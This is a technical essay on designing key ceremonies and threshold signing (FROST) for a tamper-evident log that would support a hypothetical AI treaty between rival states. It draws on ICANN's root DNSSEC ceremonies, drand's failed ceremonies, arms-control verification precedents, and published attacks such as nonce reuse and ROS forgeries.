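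A large enough group of insiders could therefore activate an HSM secretly, but they would have to get past the cameras and door controls, and someone would have to explain the broken locks and seals at the next ceremony. The Crypto Officers mainly make unauthorized use of the key hard to hide. This is valuable when most people already trust the operator, but a state that fears its rival would use the key once, during a crisis, gains little from finding out months later.

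The HSM's maker must also be trusted, because the HSM's software enforces the three-card rule and its random number generator produces the root key. Certification offers some reassurance, since the policy accepts only models that have passed, or in some cases are undergoing, a demanding security evaluation, but the standard belongs to the US government. Film of an HSM being crushed can't show that the device never released a copy of its key.

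Finally, the second facility protects the key against an earthquake in California, but both facilities are in the United States, so the same government could raid or close them.

The 3-of-7 threshold would also be too low for a treaty log, because two groups of three officers could sign conflicting statements without having a member in common. The two facilities also have no officers in common. ICANN relies on the published record to reveal any conflicting statements.

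### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, the lock on one of the safes in El Segundo jammed shortly before ceremony 40, and staff had to postpone the ceremony while a locksmith opened the safe. Having more Crypto Officers available would not have helped, because all their cards and the HSMs were behind the same two doors.

The delay lasted only days. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a list of every ceremony since 2010, dates this one to February 16, 45 days before the new signatures were needed. If the safe had stayed shut, IANA could have tried the Virginia facility. The 2022 procedure requires each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, and IANA now books the day after each ceremony as a reserve date. Staff also treat safe maintenance as a ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes scripts and film of work on both Virginia safes the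 day before the signing.

The pandemic was a bigger problem, because it kept people from travelling to either facility. On April 23, 2020, ceremony 41 signed keys for three calendar quarters instead of one, up to the end of March 2021. The next ceremony was not until February 2021, almost ten months later. It covered three more quarters, and IANA then waited another eight months before holding the next one. Verisign never ran out of signatures during those nearly 18 months.

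To sign for three quarters at once in April 2020, IANA had to relax its limit on signing in advance. Signatures normally may not expire more than 180 days after the ceremony, and only the first quarter's signatures fell within that limit. The policy's change log records an amendment on April 7, 16 days before the ceremony. The amendment allows extra signatures if there is reason to fear that later ceremonies will be impossible. ICANN and Verisign must both agree, with approval from their senior management.

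ICANN then has to keep the extra signatures locked away until they come within the usual 180 days, because nobody can withdraw a signature once it is released. If a thief stole one of Verisign's future keys, a signature already released would let the thief use that key as soon as the signature's start date arrived. Signing further ahead protects against missed ceremonies but makes a stolen Verisign key more dangerous.

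### Changing the root key

On October 11, 2026, at 14:00 UTC, the root zone switched to a new root key, KSK-2024. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned. It had received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

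Nobody had to use either root key on the day of the change, October 11, because participants at ceremony 62 had signed the keys for the quarter's second ten-day slot, which began that day, two months earlier. The four signing runs that August afternoon produced one set of signatures for going ahead with the change, one for postponing it and two for backing out. If many computers had rejected the new key, Verisign could have published a different set without waiting for another ceremony. The procedure keeps this option open until the old key is revoked.

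The change took years to prepare. The staff generated the new key in April 2024 and began publishing it beside the old one on January 11, 2025. Computers that update their own list of trusted keys wait 30 days before accepting a new one, so they should have trusted it from February 10, according to the timetable in ICANN's slides for DNS-OARC, an association of domain name operators. In a study cited in LACNIC's article, Duane Wessels of Verisign found that about 90% of the machines he could observe had accepted the key after that wait. The delay is long because of the remaining machines, since ICANN can't update other people's equipment.

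IANA's list also shows an earlier attempt, KSK-2023. Staff generated this key in April 2023 and copied it to the second facility that July, but never put it into use. They generated KSK-2024 a year later, at the event where they introduced a new type of HSM. A treaty that fixed its ceremony key in thousands of monitoring devices would face the same slow process of replacing it. The devices should have a way to accept a successor key from the start, and it should be tested before it is needed.

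### The proposal for several operators

The root key could have had more than one operator. In October 2008, before the root zone was signed, the US Department of Commerce, which then had authority over changes to the zone, asked the public how to organise the signing. One question was about an "M of N" approach, in which several operators would share control of the root key and a minimum number of them would have to take part.

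Brenden Kuerbis and Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, an academic group, had been arguing since 2007 for having several operators instead of one. They wanted to distribute the authority among independent, non-governmental organisations so that no single body or government behind it would control it. Their objection to a single operator was political, much like the objection B would have to a treaty key held by A.

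The department instead chose the present arrangement in 2009, with ICANN holding one key and Verisign the other. Speed was probably a major reason. In 2008, researchers had revealed a flaw that made DNS answers much easier to forge, and the department wanted a signed root zone soon. Several operators would have had to agree on procedures and test a less familiar system first, while HSMs that unlock with several cards were already on sale. The ceremony kept the idea of M of N by having outsiders hold the keys to the deposit boxes, though they don't operate anything.

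That outcome is weak evidence against splitting a treaty key. The department already oversaw the system, the two organisations it picked were American, and no rival had to consent before the work could start. Members of an AI treaty would have to consent, so an arrangement that all of them accept is better, even if it is slower.

### What a treaty log can borrow

The root ceremony is practical because Verisign can choose its keys months before it needs them, so ICANN can certify them in advance. Checkpoints can't be signed in advance because they depend on the log's entries, and nobody can know in August what laboratories will record in October. The parties also couldn't hold a ceremony for every checkpoint, since the treaty log needs 24 a day and Ceremony 62 had a four-hour slot for one session.

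The treaty should therefore use its ceremony key to certify operating keys, and the operating keys to sign checkpoints. Each certificate would name an operating key and the dates when the key is valid. If the parties sign separately, a certificate could list all seven operating keys and the quorum rule. The parties should split the ceremony key as well as the power to sign checkpoints, because whoever controls the ceremony key can appoint new signers.

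Certifying two quarters at a time would let the log survive one missed ceremony. The parties would have to store the second certificate safely, as ICANN did with the pandemic signatures. ICANN can lock up its own signatures, but A wouldn't trust B to lock up the certificate. The parties could instead encrypt it and split the encryption key under the same quorum rule as the ceremony key. A stolen operating key would then stay uncertified for the second quarter unless a quorum released the certificate.

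Fallback sets are riskier. At ceremony 62, the participants knowingly signed four incompatible plans for the same quarter and let the people who publish the root zone choose among them. If rival parties to a treaty did the same, whoever stored the four certificates could show different ones to different readers. If a treaty allows a fallback, the parties should record in the log which certificate is in force, and readers should reject the others.

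Inspectors may need to verify a log's checkpoints for decades, whereas root zone signatures can expire harmlessly because computers need an address only when they look it up. A thief who steals enough retired operating keys to make a quorum can sign a false checkpoint and backdate it to when the certificate was valid.

ICANN destroys its retired root keys. IANA's policy requires staff to keep a replaced key for 30 days, then delete it at each facility's next ceremony. Rival states can't verify a deletion, but they could also use the ceremony key to sign the latest checkpoint at each ceremony. Any backdated checkpoint would then have to be consistent with that one, so a thief with retired keys could no longer rewrite anything that came before it. This would add one signature to an afternoon's ceremony, and it is possible because the entries already exist by then.

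## Running a key ceremony between rival states

ICANN writes the script for its ceremonies, owns the devices and hosts everyone in its own building. Treaty members would not let one state do all of that, and each would suspect the others whenever something broke. There seems to be no public case of rival governments generating a joint signing key. The nearest examples come from companies and universities, which have found it hard even though they cooperate willingly.

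### A failed ceremony with 12 members

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, runs drand, a public source of random numbers. Its members hold shares of a joint key and use them to sign each new round's number together. The random value comes from that signature. The members generated the key for the first production network in July 2020, according to Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*. Eight days later, a ceremony to change the test network's membership timed out after three hours (drand, *testnet resharing ceremony*, 2020).

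A better-documented failure came on February 21, 2024, again on the test network, which had 12 key shares and a threshold of seven. McClurg (2024) explains in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* that only eight members could still sign. Of the other four, two had failed to complete the previous key generation, one had not updated its software, and one had lost its key pair when a newcomer overwrote it by running the wrong command. A software update before the ceremony then broke connections between members, and the network stopped for about 45 minutes.

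When the ceremony finally started, the leader's computer reported an invalid signature. The leader's team did not know whether the other members had received its proposal. It was already past midnight in Asia, so the team cancelled the run for everyone. McClurg writes that the team should first have asked the members what their computers showed, because the run might have been fine. The cancellation set off another bug that made the software reject new proposals, and the League gave up for the night, abandoning its second ceremony in a row.

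### The run sheet

Suppose the seven treaty parties want a joint 5-of-7 ceremony key. Their run sheet could look like this:

| Step | What the parties do | What can go wrong and how it shows | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Script and software | Agree on both a month ahead, then compile the software separately | The compiled files have different hashes | Any difference that nobody can explain |
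| 2. Equipment checks | Examine devices, seals and serial numbers | A seal is broken or a number is wrong | No clean spare is available |
| 3. Roll call | Confirm delegates, identity keys, software hash and threshold | A party is missing or lists a different key | Fewer than seven parties agree on the list |
| 4. Key generation | Run the protocol and record every public message | A check fails or a device goes silent | Any failed check, once all seven have reported what their devices show |
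| 5. Comparison | Read out the public key and the hash of the record | Two parties have different values | Any mismatch; nobody deletes anything yet |
| 6. Test signatures | Have two different quorums sign a test text | A signature or one party's contribution is invalid | Any failure; discard the key |
| 7. Sealing | Put each device in a numbered, tamper-evident bag | A device has been out of its owner's sight | Any such gap; discard the key |
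| 8. Signed transcript | Sign the full record with all seven identity keys | A party refuses to sign | Nobody uses the key until all seven have signed |

An identity key is the long-term key a party uses to sign its messages during the ceremony. drand members follow the same order, making their long-term keys and listing them in a shared file before they generate the joint key.

One delegate, perhaps from a neutral state, could read out the steps. That delegate should not be able to cancel the run alone or operate anyone else's device. If a run is cancelled, the next attempt needs new random numbers, and the parties should rehearse both a restart and a successful run.

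Treaty parties could borrow some useful habits from Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software. Sigstore's planners wanted each participant to have a sealed hardware key for the event, a sealed backup and an unsealed key for practice, according to a planning note. Sigstore also keeps the files of failed ceremonies in a folder named "defunct", according to the instructions in its *root signing*. Treaty parties should keep such records too, since a party that causes three failures in a row may be doing it deliberately.

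For the test signatures, A to E could form one quorum and C to G the other, so that every share is used. The signed text should be clearly labeled as a test, because a ceremony key's signature on anything resembling a certificate would create a real certificate. A test in which four parties try to sign and fail would prove little, since the software may simply block the attempt. The fact that every party published exactly five commitments during key generation is better evidence of the threshold.

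A and B must decide whose hash function to use for the transcript. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) addresses the same problem in a scheme for tracking warheads by combining an American hash function with a Russian one, so that the record stays secure as long as either function does. A and B could likewise each choose one for the transcript. A delegate who objects to something should write the objection into the transcript before signing, which gives a party an alternative to refusing to sign.

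### One shared device or seven

The parties could inspect a single HSM together and generate the key inside it, or each could bring its own device. Arms-control researchers have spent decades on the problem of sharing a device. When inspectors measure a warhead, the host fears that the instrument will reveal the weapon's design, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the instrument. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) observes that both sides typically want to be the last to have access to the instrument, but only one of them can be.

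Their solution starts with a joint design in which both sides understand every part. The host examines several identical copies. The inspectors then choose one at random for the measurement and take at least one other home to dismantle. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares and test the chosen instrument together.

Suppose A supplies 20 identical HSMs, and B picks one to use and five to dismantle. B will find out if A has rigged all 20, but if A has rigged only one, there is a 5% chance that B uses it. A's best plan is to rig three, which gives an 8% chance that B uses a rigged device and finds nothing wrong with the five it dismantles. This plan also has a 60% chance of exposing A. These figures assume that dismantling a device always reveals tampering, which is doubtful when the change is inside a chip.

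MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that examining one copy provides evidence about the other only if both stay unchanged after selection. Somebody therefore has to watch the HSM in the host's building until the ceremony is over, while B's staff guard the other copies on the way home. Small devices are easier to carry, but they are also harder to keep in sight.

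Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research have not produced a widely accepted instrument for verifying warheads. Their prototype uses the 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors. Its designers could not have foreseen this use, so they had no reason to plant a back door. A ceremony key signs so rarely that a party worried about modern chips might accept a very slow processor for it too.

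A key ceremony can mostly avoid the problem, because each party's device handles only that party's secrets. The other parties can check the device's published values mathematically, without trusting the device itself. A hidden fault in a shared HSM could expose the whole key, but a fault in A's device could expose only one of the five shares needed to sign. Seven separate devices are therefore much better than one shared HSM, even though they need special firmware and have to work together.

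If the parties meet in one place, the host may suspect that a visitor's device contains a microphone, and the visitor may suspect that customs officers have altered it. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which settled procedures for the START nuclear treaty, had rules for radiation detectors that inspectors brought with them. Within five days of arrival, the host could partly take the detectors apart, with the inspectors present and without damaging them. The inspectors could then confirm that the detectors still worked. Before the first use, the inspectors also had to hand over one of each item for the host to buy or examine.

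A ceremony could apply these rules to arriving devices, which hold no secrets yet. After the ceremony each device contains a key share, so the treaty would have to exempt it from any search on the way out. The owner could still add a simple seal. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 used rolls of punched paper tape as keys, each stamped on the side. Anyone who unrolled a tape could not rewind it with exactly the same tension, so the stamp came out distorted, as the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) explains.

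### The same software, compiled seven times

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because each contains the time it was compiled. A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Each party can then inspect the code and compile it at home. If A distributed a compiled file with a back door that isn't in the source code, its hash would differ from the one the other parties get.

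A reproducible build also reproduces any flaw in the source code. From June 2024 to February 2025, drand's software let one member send key-generation commands to the other members' computers as if it were their operator. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes how a dishonest member could have removed members one by one, accepted each change on behalf of those remaining, and lowered the threshold until it could recover the whole private key by itself. McClurg is confident that nobody did so on any major network, because the attack would have been obvious.

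Reviewers had read every line of the new version, and auditors had checked the changes to the cryptography, but the review covered 70,000 lines. A developer at a member organisation, who was writing a separate version of drand in another programming language, found the flaw. The drand team released a fix the next day. In a treaty ceremony, a signer's device should accept decisions only from its own keypad, so that nobody can agree on the signer's behalf by sending it a message.

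Separately written programs don't catch every error either. In March 2023 the League launched a network with 21 members and a threshold of 11, whose signatures did not follow a forthcoming standard. The team's own checking program and two Rust programs by outsiders all accepted the signatures (Romailler, 2023, *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*). The error was discovered when somebody tried a C++ program. It didn't make drand insecure, but the League voted to retire the network and generate a new key. Before putting the public key into any monitoring device, the treaty parties should have their test signatures checked by programmers who have worked only from the published standard.

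Different parties could also run different programs during the ceremony. With two programs, four parties would run one and three the other, so a flaw in one program that leaks shares would expose at most four. But a dishonest party in the group of three could add its own share and reach five. With three programs, run by three, two and two parties, a flaw in one program plus one dishonest party would give at most four shares. Using more programs increases the risk of the connection failures that drand had in 2024, and there is more software to keep up to date. Blockworks reports that the cryptocurrency network THORChain ran an old copy of a threshold-signing library that had never received later security patches.

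### Random numbers that somebody can guess

Each party contributes a secret random number to the joint key. Suppose party B's device has a faulty generator that produces only about four billion different numbers. B's number looks random, but B also publishes a commitment to it. An attacker who knows about the fault can compute the commitment for each of the four billion candidates and find the one that matches. This would take an ordinary computer roughly a day.

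The attacker then knows B's number but not the private key, which is the sum of all seven numbers. One fairly chosen number that stays secret is enough to protect the key, because the proofs of possession stop the other parties from choosing theirs to cancel it out.

B's key share is less safe. A device often uses the same generator to make the keys that protect its private messages. If the attacker can guess those keys too, it can read the values the other six parties send to B and add them to B's own value to get B's key share. If five parties bought the same faulty device, the attacker could get five shares and sign alone.

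The honest contribution also gives less protection under the both-rivals rule, where A alone holds one piece of the key. If A's random number generator is faulty, an attacker who finds that piece can sign with B and three others, so A loses its veto. A and B therefore each need good random numbers, whatever the other parties do.

Testing a device's output catches only crude faults. A dishonest manufacturer can have the device encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key the manufacturer knows, and the results will pass every statistical test. A party that doubts its device can add randomness from another source. A hundred rolls of an ordinary die give about 258 bits, slightly more than a key needs. The device should display a hash of its own number before staff enter the rolls, because a device that received the rolls first could generate a number to cancel them.

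The Washington-Moscow hotline is a precedent for states supplying their own randomness. Both ends used the same model of Norwegian cipher machine, but the Soviets insisted on producing their own keys. According to Crypto Museum, each side made its own random key tapes and sent them by courier to its embassy, which delivered them to the other side's terminal.

### Messages hidden in signatures

A dishonest device can also leak secrets through the signatures it makes. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Gustavus Simmons recalls discovering this while studying a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have needed signed messages that the United States could not forge, but Simmons found that the signatures could carry hidden messages through what he called subliminal channels.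 Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo in 1,000 and so reveal a missile's location. The United States never used the plan, though ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons blamed its cost, not this weakness.

The channel exists because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. A dishonest device can generate signatures until one matches the bits it wants to leak under a secret code, then release that one. Hiding eight bits this way takes 256 attempts on average, and the result passes every check. At that rate, an operating key's device could leak a 256-bit key share in 32 signatures, or 32 hours of checkpoints. Simmons wrote in 1998 that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in a single signature.

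The danger comes from a device whose maker, or whose maker's government, can extract B's share from the public log. B's government has little reason to fear this from a device it designed itself.

Signature schemes without a random input mostly prevent a device from hiding signals in its signatures. drand uses one called BLS, in which the signer multiplies its private key by a hash of the message, as Cloudflare's *randomness generation* explains. Each message then has only one valid signature under a given key, so the device can't encode anything by choosing between valid signatures. It could still signal by answering late or not at all, but only slowly.

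For schemes that need random numbers, the parties can narrow the channel in other ways. If every signer must fix its random number before seeing the others', no single device controls the final joint signature. A fixed message format removes optional fields where a device could hide text, and signing only a few times a year gives a device few chances to leak anything. Key generation remains a gap because each device publishes several random-looking values that could contain a message.

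### Rooms, visas and cameras

Meeting in person gives the host power over the other parties. It could delay a visa for G's only technician, or refuse one the week before the ceremony. The treaty could require each party to name several delegates a year ahead and the host to issue them long-term visas. G's embassy in the host country could also supply a stand-in. An uncommitted state such as F would be the natural host, though A and B would each worry about the other's influence there.

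Remote key generation avoids moving the devices. drand's developers wanted this partly because members were tired of getting up early or staying up late for ceremonies. Version 2 lets members join at any time over several days, and drand's *ceremony for a new bn254 network* (2024) announced a key generation that would run over a week. Participants can't watch one another, but watching A's technician press a button doesn't reveal what A's device is doing.

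The best arrangement for a treaty is probably to keep each device at home, in a room its owner controls, while delegates from all seven parties meet in one place. Each delegate receives the public key and the record's hash from home over a secure embassy line and reads them aloud. An attacker on the internet could not make two parties accept different keys without also corrupting those lines. Visa problems cannot keep a signer's device out of the ceremony, and a replacement delegate only needs to be able to read a few lines of characters.

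A livestream like ICANN's would let outsiders hear the same characters at the same moment. ICANN recommends that observers read the draft script beforehand, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*. Sigstore planned a larger role for viewers of its first ceremony, in June 2021, which was to have five keyholders from Red Hat, Google, New York University and Purdue University. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* describes a plan for viewers to check each new public key as it appeared online, then copy the signed result to as many places as possible. All five keyholders had to sign the first file, and a majority could approve later changes. Each holder had a separate key, so Sigstore avoided joint key generation.

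Cameras can also create false confidence. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (Johnston and Warner, 2020) uses the term "ceremonial security" for procedures that look protective but hardly hinder a malicious adversary. Hours of film of sealed devices would fit that description, since the film wouldn't show whether a key share had been copied. Filming the delegates as they read out the public key is more useful, because it makes it hard to give different states different keys.

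The parties should publish the script, the source code, all commitments and proofs, the test signatures and a list of everything that went wrong. They could keep delegates' names, storage sites and equipment reports among themselves. Each party must keep its PINs and key shares secret, even from the others. The public record should leave out the encrypted messages that delivered the shares, because someone who breaks the encryption years later could read them.

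### What an absent state can check

A government that sent nobody to the ceremony could do the following with the published record and its own computers:

1. Compile the source code and compare the file's hash with the one from the roll call.
2. Get each party's identity key from that party's government, then verify the seven signatures on the transcript.
3. Verify each party's proof of possession and count its five commitments.
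4. Multiply the seven first commitments and compare the result with the joint public key.
5. Verify both test signatures using software that it wrote or chose itself.
6. Ask A's and B's embassies separately for the transcript's hash and compare the answers.

The sixth check guards against a false transcript made for one audience. A and B would both have to give the same false answer, which rivals are unlikely to arrange. drand allows a simpler version of this check by publishing each network's public key and a hash of its group details on servers anyone can query. In *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, Romailler (2023) advises users to hard-code the public key in their software so that an attacker can't replace it later.

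These checks would establish that all seven governments accept the same key, that signing with it takes five shares, and that each government knew the number it contributed. They can't detect a weak random number, a stolen share or a secret pact among five parties. An absent state could also ask for evidence that the shares still work. It would send a random string, and at the next ceremony a quorum would sign a test text containing that string. A valid signature would prove that holders of at least five shares had used them after the request arrived.

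## Signing a checkpoint, step by step

Every hour after the ceremony, the operator, who stores the log, sends all seven signers a proposed checkpoint. At least five must contribute to its signature. A signer's device can produce a valid contribution for any text, so the protection depends on the checks the device runs before signing.

### Before the device signs anything

Suppose the operator changes "40 hours" to "4 hours" in an old entry, recomputes the tree and sends the new root to all seven signers. If their devices sign whatever arrives, five honest parties will sign the false history within seconds. The operator will have forged a checkpoint alone and without a key share, even though the 5-of-7 threshold is meant to require five conspirators.

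Connolly and colleagues recommend in RFC 9591 that signers check their input so that they don't become "signing oracles" for arbitrary messages, but leave the details to each application. For a treaty log, the device could require the following:

1. The text follows the checkpoint format and names the right log.
2. If the new log is longer than the last one the device signed, a consistency proof connects the two.
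3. If the size is the same, the root hash is the same too, because the device must never sign two different checkpoints of one size. It refuses any smaller size.
4. The newest time entry in the log is within five minutes of the device's own clock.

If all four conditions hold, the device saves the new size and root hash in permanent memory, and only then releases its contribution.

The device only has to store the last checkpoint it signed. Each checkpoint it signs extends the one before, so a log that extends the last one extends them all. Verifying the proof takes a few dozen hashes for a log of a million entries, so even a slow device can do it.

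The time check prevents late signing. Without it, the operator could edit entries for four days and then get Monday's checkpoint signed on Friday. Readers would think nobody could have changed those entries since Monday.

Each device saves the root before releasing its contribution, in case the power fails between the two steps. A device that had released its contribution without saving the root could restart and sign a different root for the same log size. If it saves first, the worst outcome is a missing contribution, and the device can still sign the same text again. A device should also count a checkpoint as signed even if the operator reports that the attempt failed, because the operator could have completed the signature and kept it.

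Any two quorums of five share at least three parties, so two conflicting checkpoints can now both be signed only if at least three devices skip these checks. When each party signs with its own key, its device only has to sign the text and send the result, but a joint signature takes more steps.

### FROST's two rounds

FROST produces a Schnorr signature that ordinary Ed25519 software can verify. The signers usually communicate through a coordinator, a computer that relays their messages and adds up their contributions. Each signer i has a key share sᵢ, and everyone knows the joint public key Y and each party's public value Yᵢ = g^sᵢ.

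In the first round, each signer picks two nonces, which are secret random numbers for a single use. It keeps the nonces dᵢ and eᵢ and sends the coordinator two commitments:

Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ

In the second round, the coordinator sends every signer the checkpoint M and a list L of all the participants' commitments. Each signer confirms that its own commitments are on the list, runs its checks on M, and then makes four calculations:

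1. The binding factors, one for each signer on the list: ρᵢ = H₁(Y, M, L, i)
2. The joint nonce commitment: R = product of Dᵢ · Eᵢ^ρᵢ over all signers on the list
3. The challenge: c = H₂(R, Y, M)
4. Its own signature share: zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c

H₁ and H₂ are hash functions that output a number, and λᵢ is the factor from Shamir's method that turns this group's key shares into the private key. The signer sends zᵢ to the coordinator and deletes its two nonces.

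The coordinator adds the signature shares to get z, and the signature is the pair (R, z). A reader computes c from the same hash and tests whether

g^z = R · Y^c

The test works because the terms λᵢ·sᵢ add up to the private key s. The total z is therefore the sum of the nonce terms plus s·c, as if one signer had held the whole key. But nobody has calculated s, because each signer multiplied its own share by c and added its nonce terms to hide the result.

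Software can get these steps wrong. NCC Group (2023) audited the Zcash Foundation's FROST code and warned that malicious signing packages might allow forgeries without other participants noticing. The audit also found that the code lacked a check on the list of participants, which could weaken the threshold. A signer's device should therefore do its own count of the names on the list and reject duplicates.

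The both-rivals rule needs only a small change to these formulas. A and B each use a factor of 1 with their own piece of the key, and the other three signers use the factors for a 3-of-5 split. This variant would need its own security review.

### A signature small enough to check by hand

This example uses the 2-of-3 key from the key generation example, with shares 1 and 4 at positions 1 and 2 and public key 6. As before, g is 2, exponents are remainders after division by 11, and public values are remainders after division by 23. The example leaves out the binding factors to keep the arithmetic short, so each signer has only one nonce.

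| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Key share | 1 | 4 |
| Factor λ | 2 | −1 |
| Nonce | 4 | 3 |
| Nonce commitment | 2⁴ = 16 | 2³ = 8 |
| Signature share | 4 + 2 × 1 × 5 = 14, which leaves 3 | 3 − 1 × 4 × 5 = −17, which leaves 5 |

The joint nonce commitment R is 16 × 8 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. Suppose hashing R with the public key and the checkpoint gives the challenge 5, which both parties use in the last row. The coordinator adds the partial signatures, 3 and 5, to get 8, so the signature is (13, 8).

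A reader computes 2⁸ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The other side of the test, 13 · 6⁵, leaves the same remainder, so the signature is valid. The private key, 9, never appeared during signing.

### What a repeated nonce reveals

Suppose party 1's device restarts from an old backup and uses the nonce 4 again, this time with the challenge 8. Its new signature share is 4 + 2 × 1 × 8 = 20, which leaves 9. Anyone who saw both shares can subtract them, and the nonce cancels:

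9 − 3 = 2 × (key share) × (8 − 5)

The left side is 6, so the key share is 1. In full FROST, each signer has two nonces and the binding factor changes from one signing to the next, so this calculation takes three signatures instead of two, all made with the same nonce pair. RFC 9591 forbids reusing nonces even once.

A single Ed25519 signer avoids reusing a nonce for different messages by computing it from its key and the message, so the same message always gives the same signature. This is unsafe for joint signatures, because a dishonest party can ask for the same checkpoint to be signed twice and change its own nonce commitment the second time. The honest party then uses the same nonce with a different challenge, which lets the dishonest party calculate the honest party's key share.

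FROST instead makes each nonce by hashing 32 fresh random bytes with the key share. If the random number generator is predictable, an attacker still can't compute the nonce without the key share. But if the generator produces the same bytes twice, the nonce repeats. A copied or restored device might repeat bytes this way, and it might also have lost its record of the last checkpoint it signed. Treaty signers should therefore never back up nonces, and should make new ones for every attempt. Some systems prepare large batches of nonces to save time, but an hourly log doesn't need to.

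### Forgeries from many open sessions

Drijvers and colleagues found an attack against CoSi that uses many simultaneous signing sessions with one honest party. Fresh nonces don't stop it. The checks on the checkpoint don't either, because the attacker can use the same genuine checkpoint in every session and claim that the previous attempts failed.

Suppose the honest party is C, the scheme has no binding factors, and C's nonces in the sessions are r₁, r₂ and so on. In each session, C publishes its commitment, receives a challenge cᵢ and answers rᵢ + λ·s·cᵢ. The sum of these answers is

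(r₁ + r₂ + …) + λ·s·(c₁ + c₂ + …)

This is also the answer C would give in a single session whose nonce was the sum of the nonces and whose challenge was the sum of the challenges. If the challenges add up to the challenge for a false checkpoint, C has unknowingly helped to sign that checkpoint.

In each session, the attacker sees C's commitment and then tries many nonces of its own to build a long list of possible challenges. It then searches for a set of challenges, one from each list, that add up to the right value. Blockstream's *Insecure Shortcuts in MuSig* describes this search for four sessions. The attacker merges the lists in pairs, keeps only sums whose last 86 bits are right, and compares the two merged lists. More sessions make the search much easier.

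*On the (in)security of ROS*, by Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, describes a way to avoid most of the search. With 256 open sessions, the attacker needs only two possible challenges for each. It weights the sessions so that switching from the first challenge to the second adds 1 to the total in the first session, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. These weights determine the false checkpoint's challenge in advance. The attacker then writes the amount it needs in binary and uses each digit to choose between the two challenges in the corresponding session.

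| Open sessions | Work for a forgery |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 2⁵⁵ steps |
| 128 | about 2³² steps |
| 256 | seconds on an ordinary computer |

With about 128 sessions, the older search took roughly 8,000 times as many steps. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) have since broken a related type of signature in a few seconds with only 192 sessions.

The attack also works on the threshold signature scheme by Gennaro and his co-authors if the signers create their nonces with Pedersen's protocol. The scheme's proof is correct, but it assumes that signers finish one session before starting the next. The January 2020 version of FROST had the same weakness.

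Komlo and Goldberg added the binding factors on July 19, 2020. Each factor depends on the checkpoint and on everyone's commitments, so if the attacker changes either to steer the challenge, C's effective nonce, dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ, changes too. The attacker can no longer fix the sum of C's nonces before choosing the challenges.

Limiting the number of open sessions is still a sensible precaution, but it is easy to get wrong when a device restarts or several coordinators contact it at once.

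### What the latest proofs cover

Security proofs for FROST differ in how strongly they guarantee who contributed to a valid signature. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ranks these guarantees from 0 to 4. Suppose an attacker controls two of the seven treaty parties. At level 0, a valid signature means that at least one honest party contributed to signing that checkpoint. At level 1, it means that at least three did, as a 5-of-7 threshold should guarantee. At level 4, every honest party on the session's list must have taken part, so nobody can falsely list C as a signer.

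FROST reaches level 3 if a trusted dealer generates the key, and level 4 if each signer also signs its nonce commitments with a separate key, such as a treaty party's identity key. With distributed key generation, the proofs that Wang and colleagues cite for FROST directly establish only level 0. Level 1 follows, but with a weaker security bound that depends on the size of the group. For a 5-of-7 key, the attacker's chance of success could be up to 35 times higher than at level 0, because there are 35 ways to choose four parties from seven. This increase hardly matters when the chance at level 0 is extremely small.

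A faster variant, FROST2, uses one binding factor for all signers. RFC 9591 advises against FROST2 because it loses the guarantee that the signers who started a session are the ones who finished it. Wang and colleagues fix this in FROST2+, which they prove reaches level 4 even with distributed key generation. FROST2+ is 64% to 79% faster than FROST when signers prepare nonces in advance. An hourly log doesn't need the speed, but the stronger proof could be a reason to consider FROST2+ once other cryptographers have studied it.

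Older security proofs assume that the attacker picks its victims before the first signing. A hostile intelligence service would more likely watch the log for months and then decide whose device to attack. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz et al., 2025) proves that FROST withstands an attacker who chooses victims during the key's use, but only up to half the number of parties the older proofs allow. For a 5-of-7 key, that means two parties instead of four. Covering all four requires assuming that a newly defined search problem is hard.

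*A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) showed why some such assumption is necessary. It describes an attack that uses the parties' public values to work out whose key shares to steal. The attacker would not need to observe any signings, but the attack would work only if a related search problem turns out to be easy. In a January 2026 talk, *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, Crites noted that this problem is equivalent to a well-studied one about error-correcting codes, and that nobody currently knows an easy way to solve it.

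With seven parties, an attacker who picks four victims at random in advance has at least a 1 in 35 chance of choosing the right ones. Waiting to choose therefore improves an attacker's chances by a factor of 35 at most, and the older proofs already rule out an attacker who picks in advance. This argument doesn't work for a system that needs 67 of 100 signers, because there are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 66 victims.

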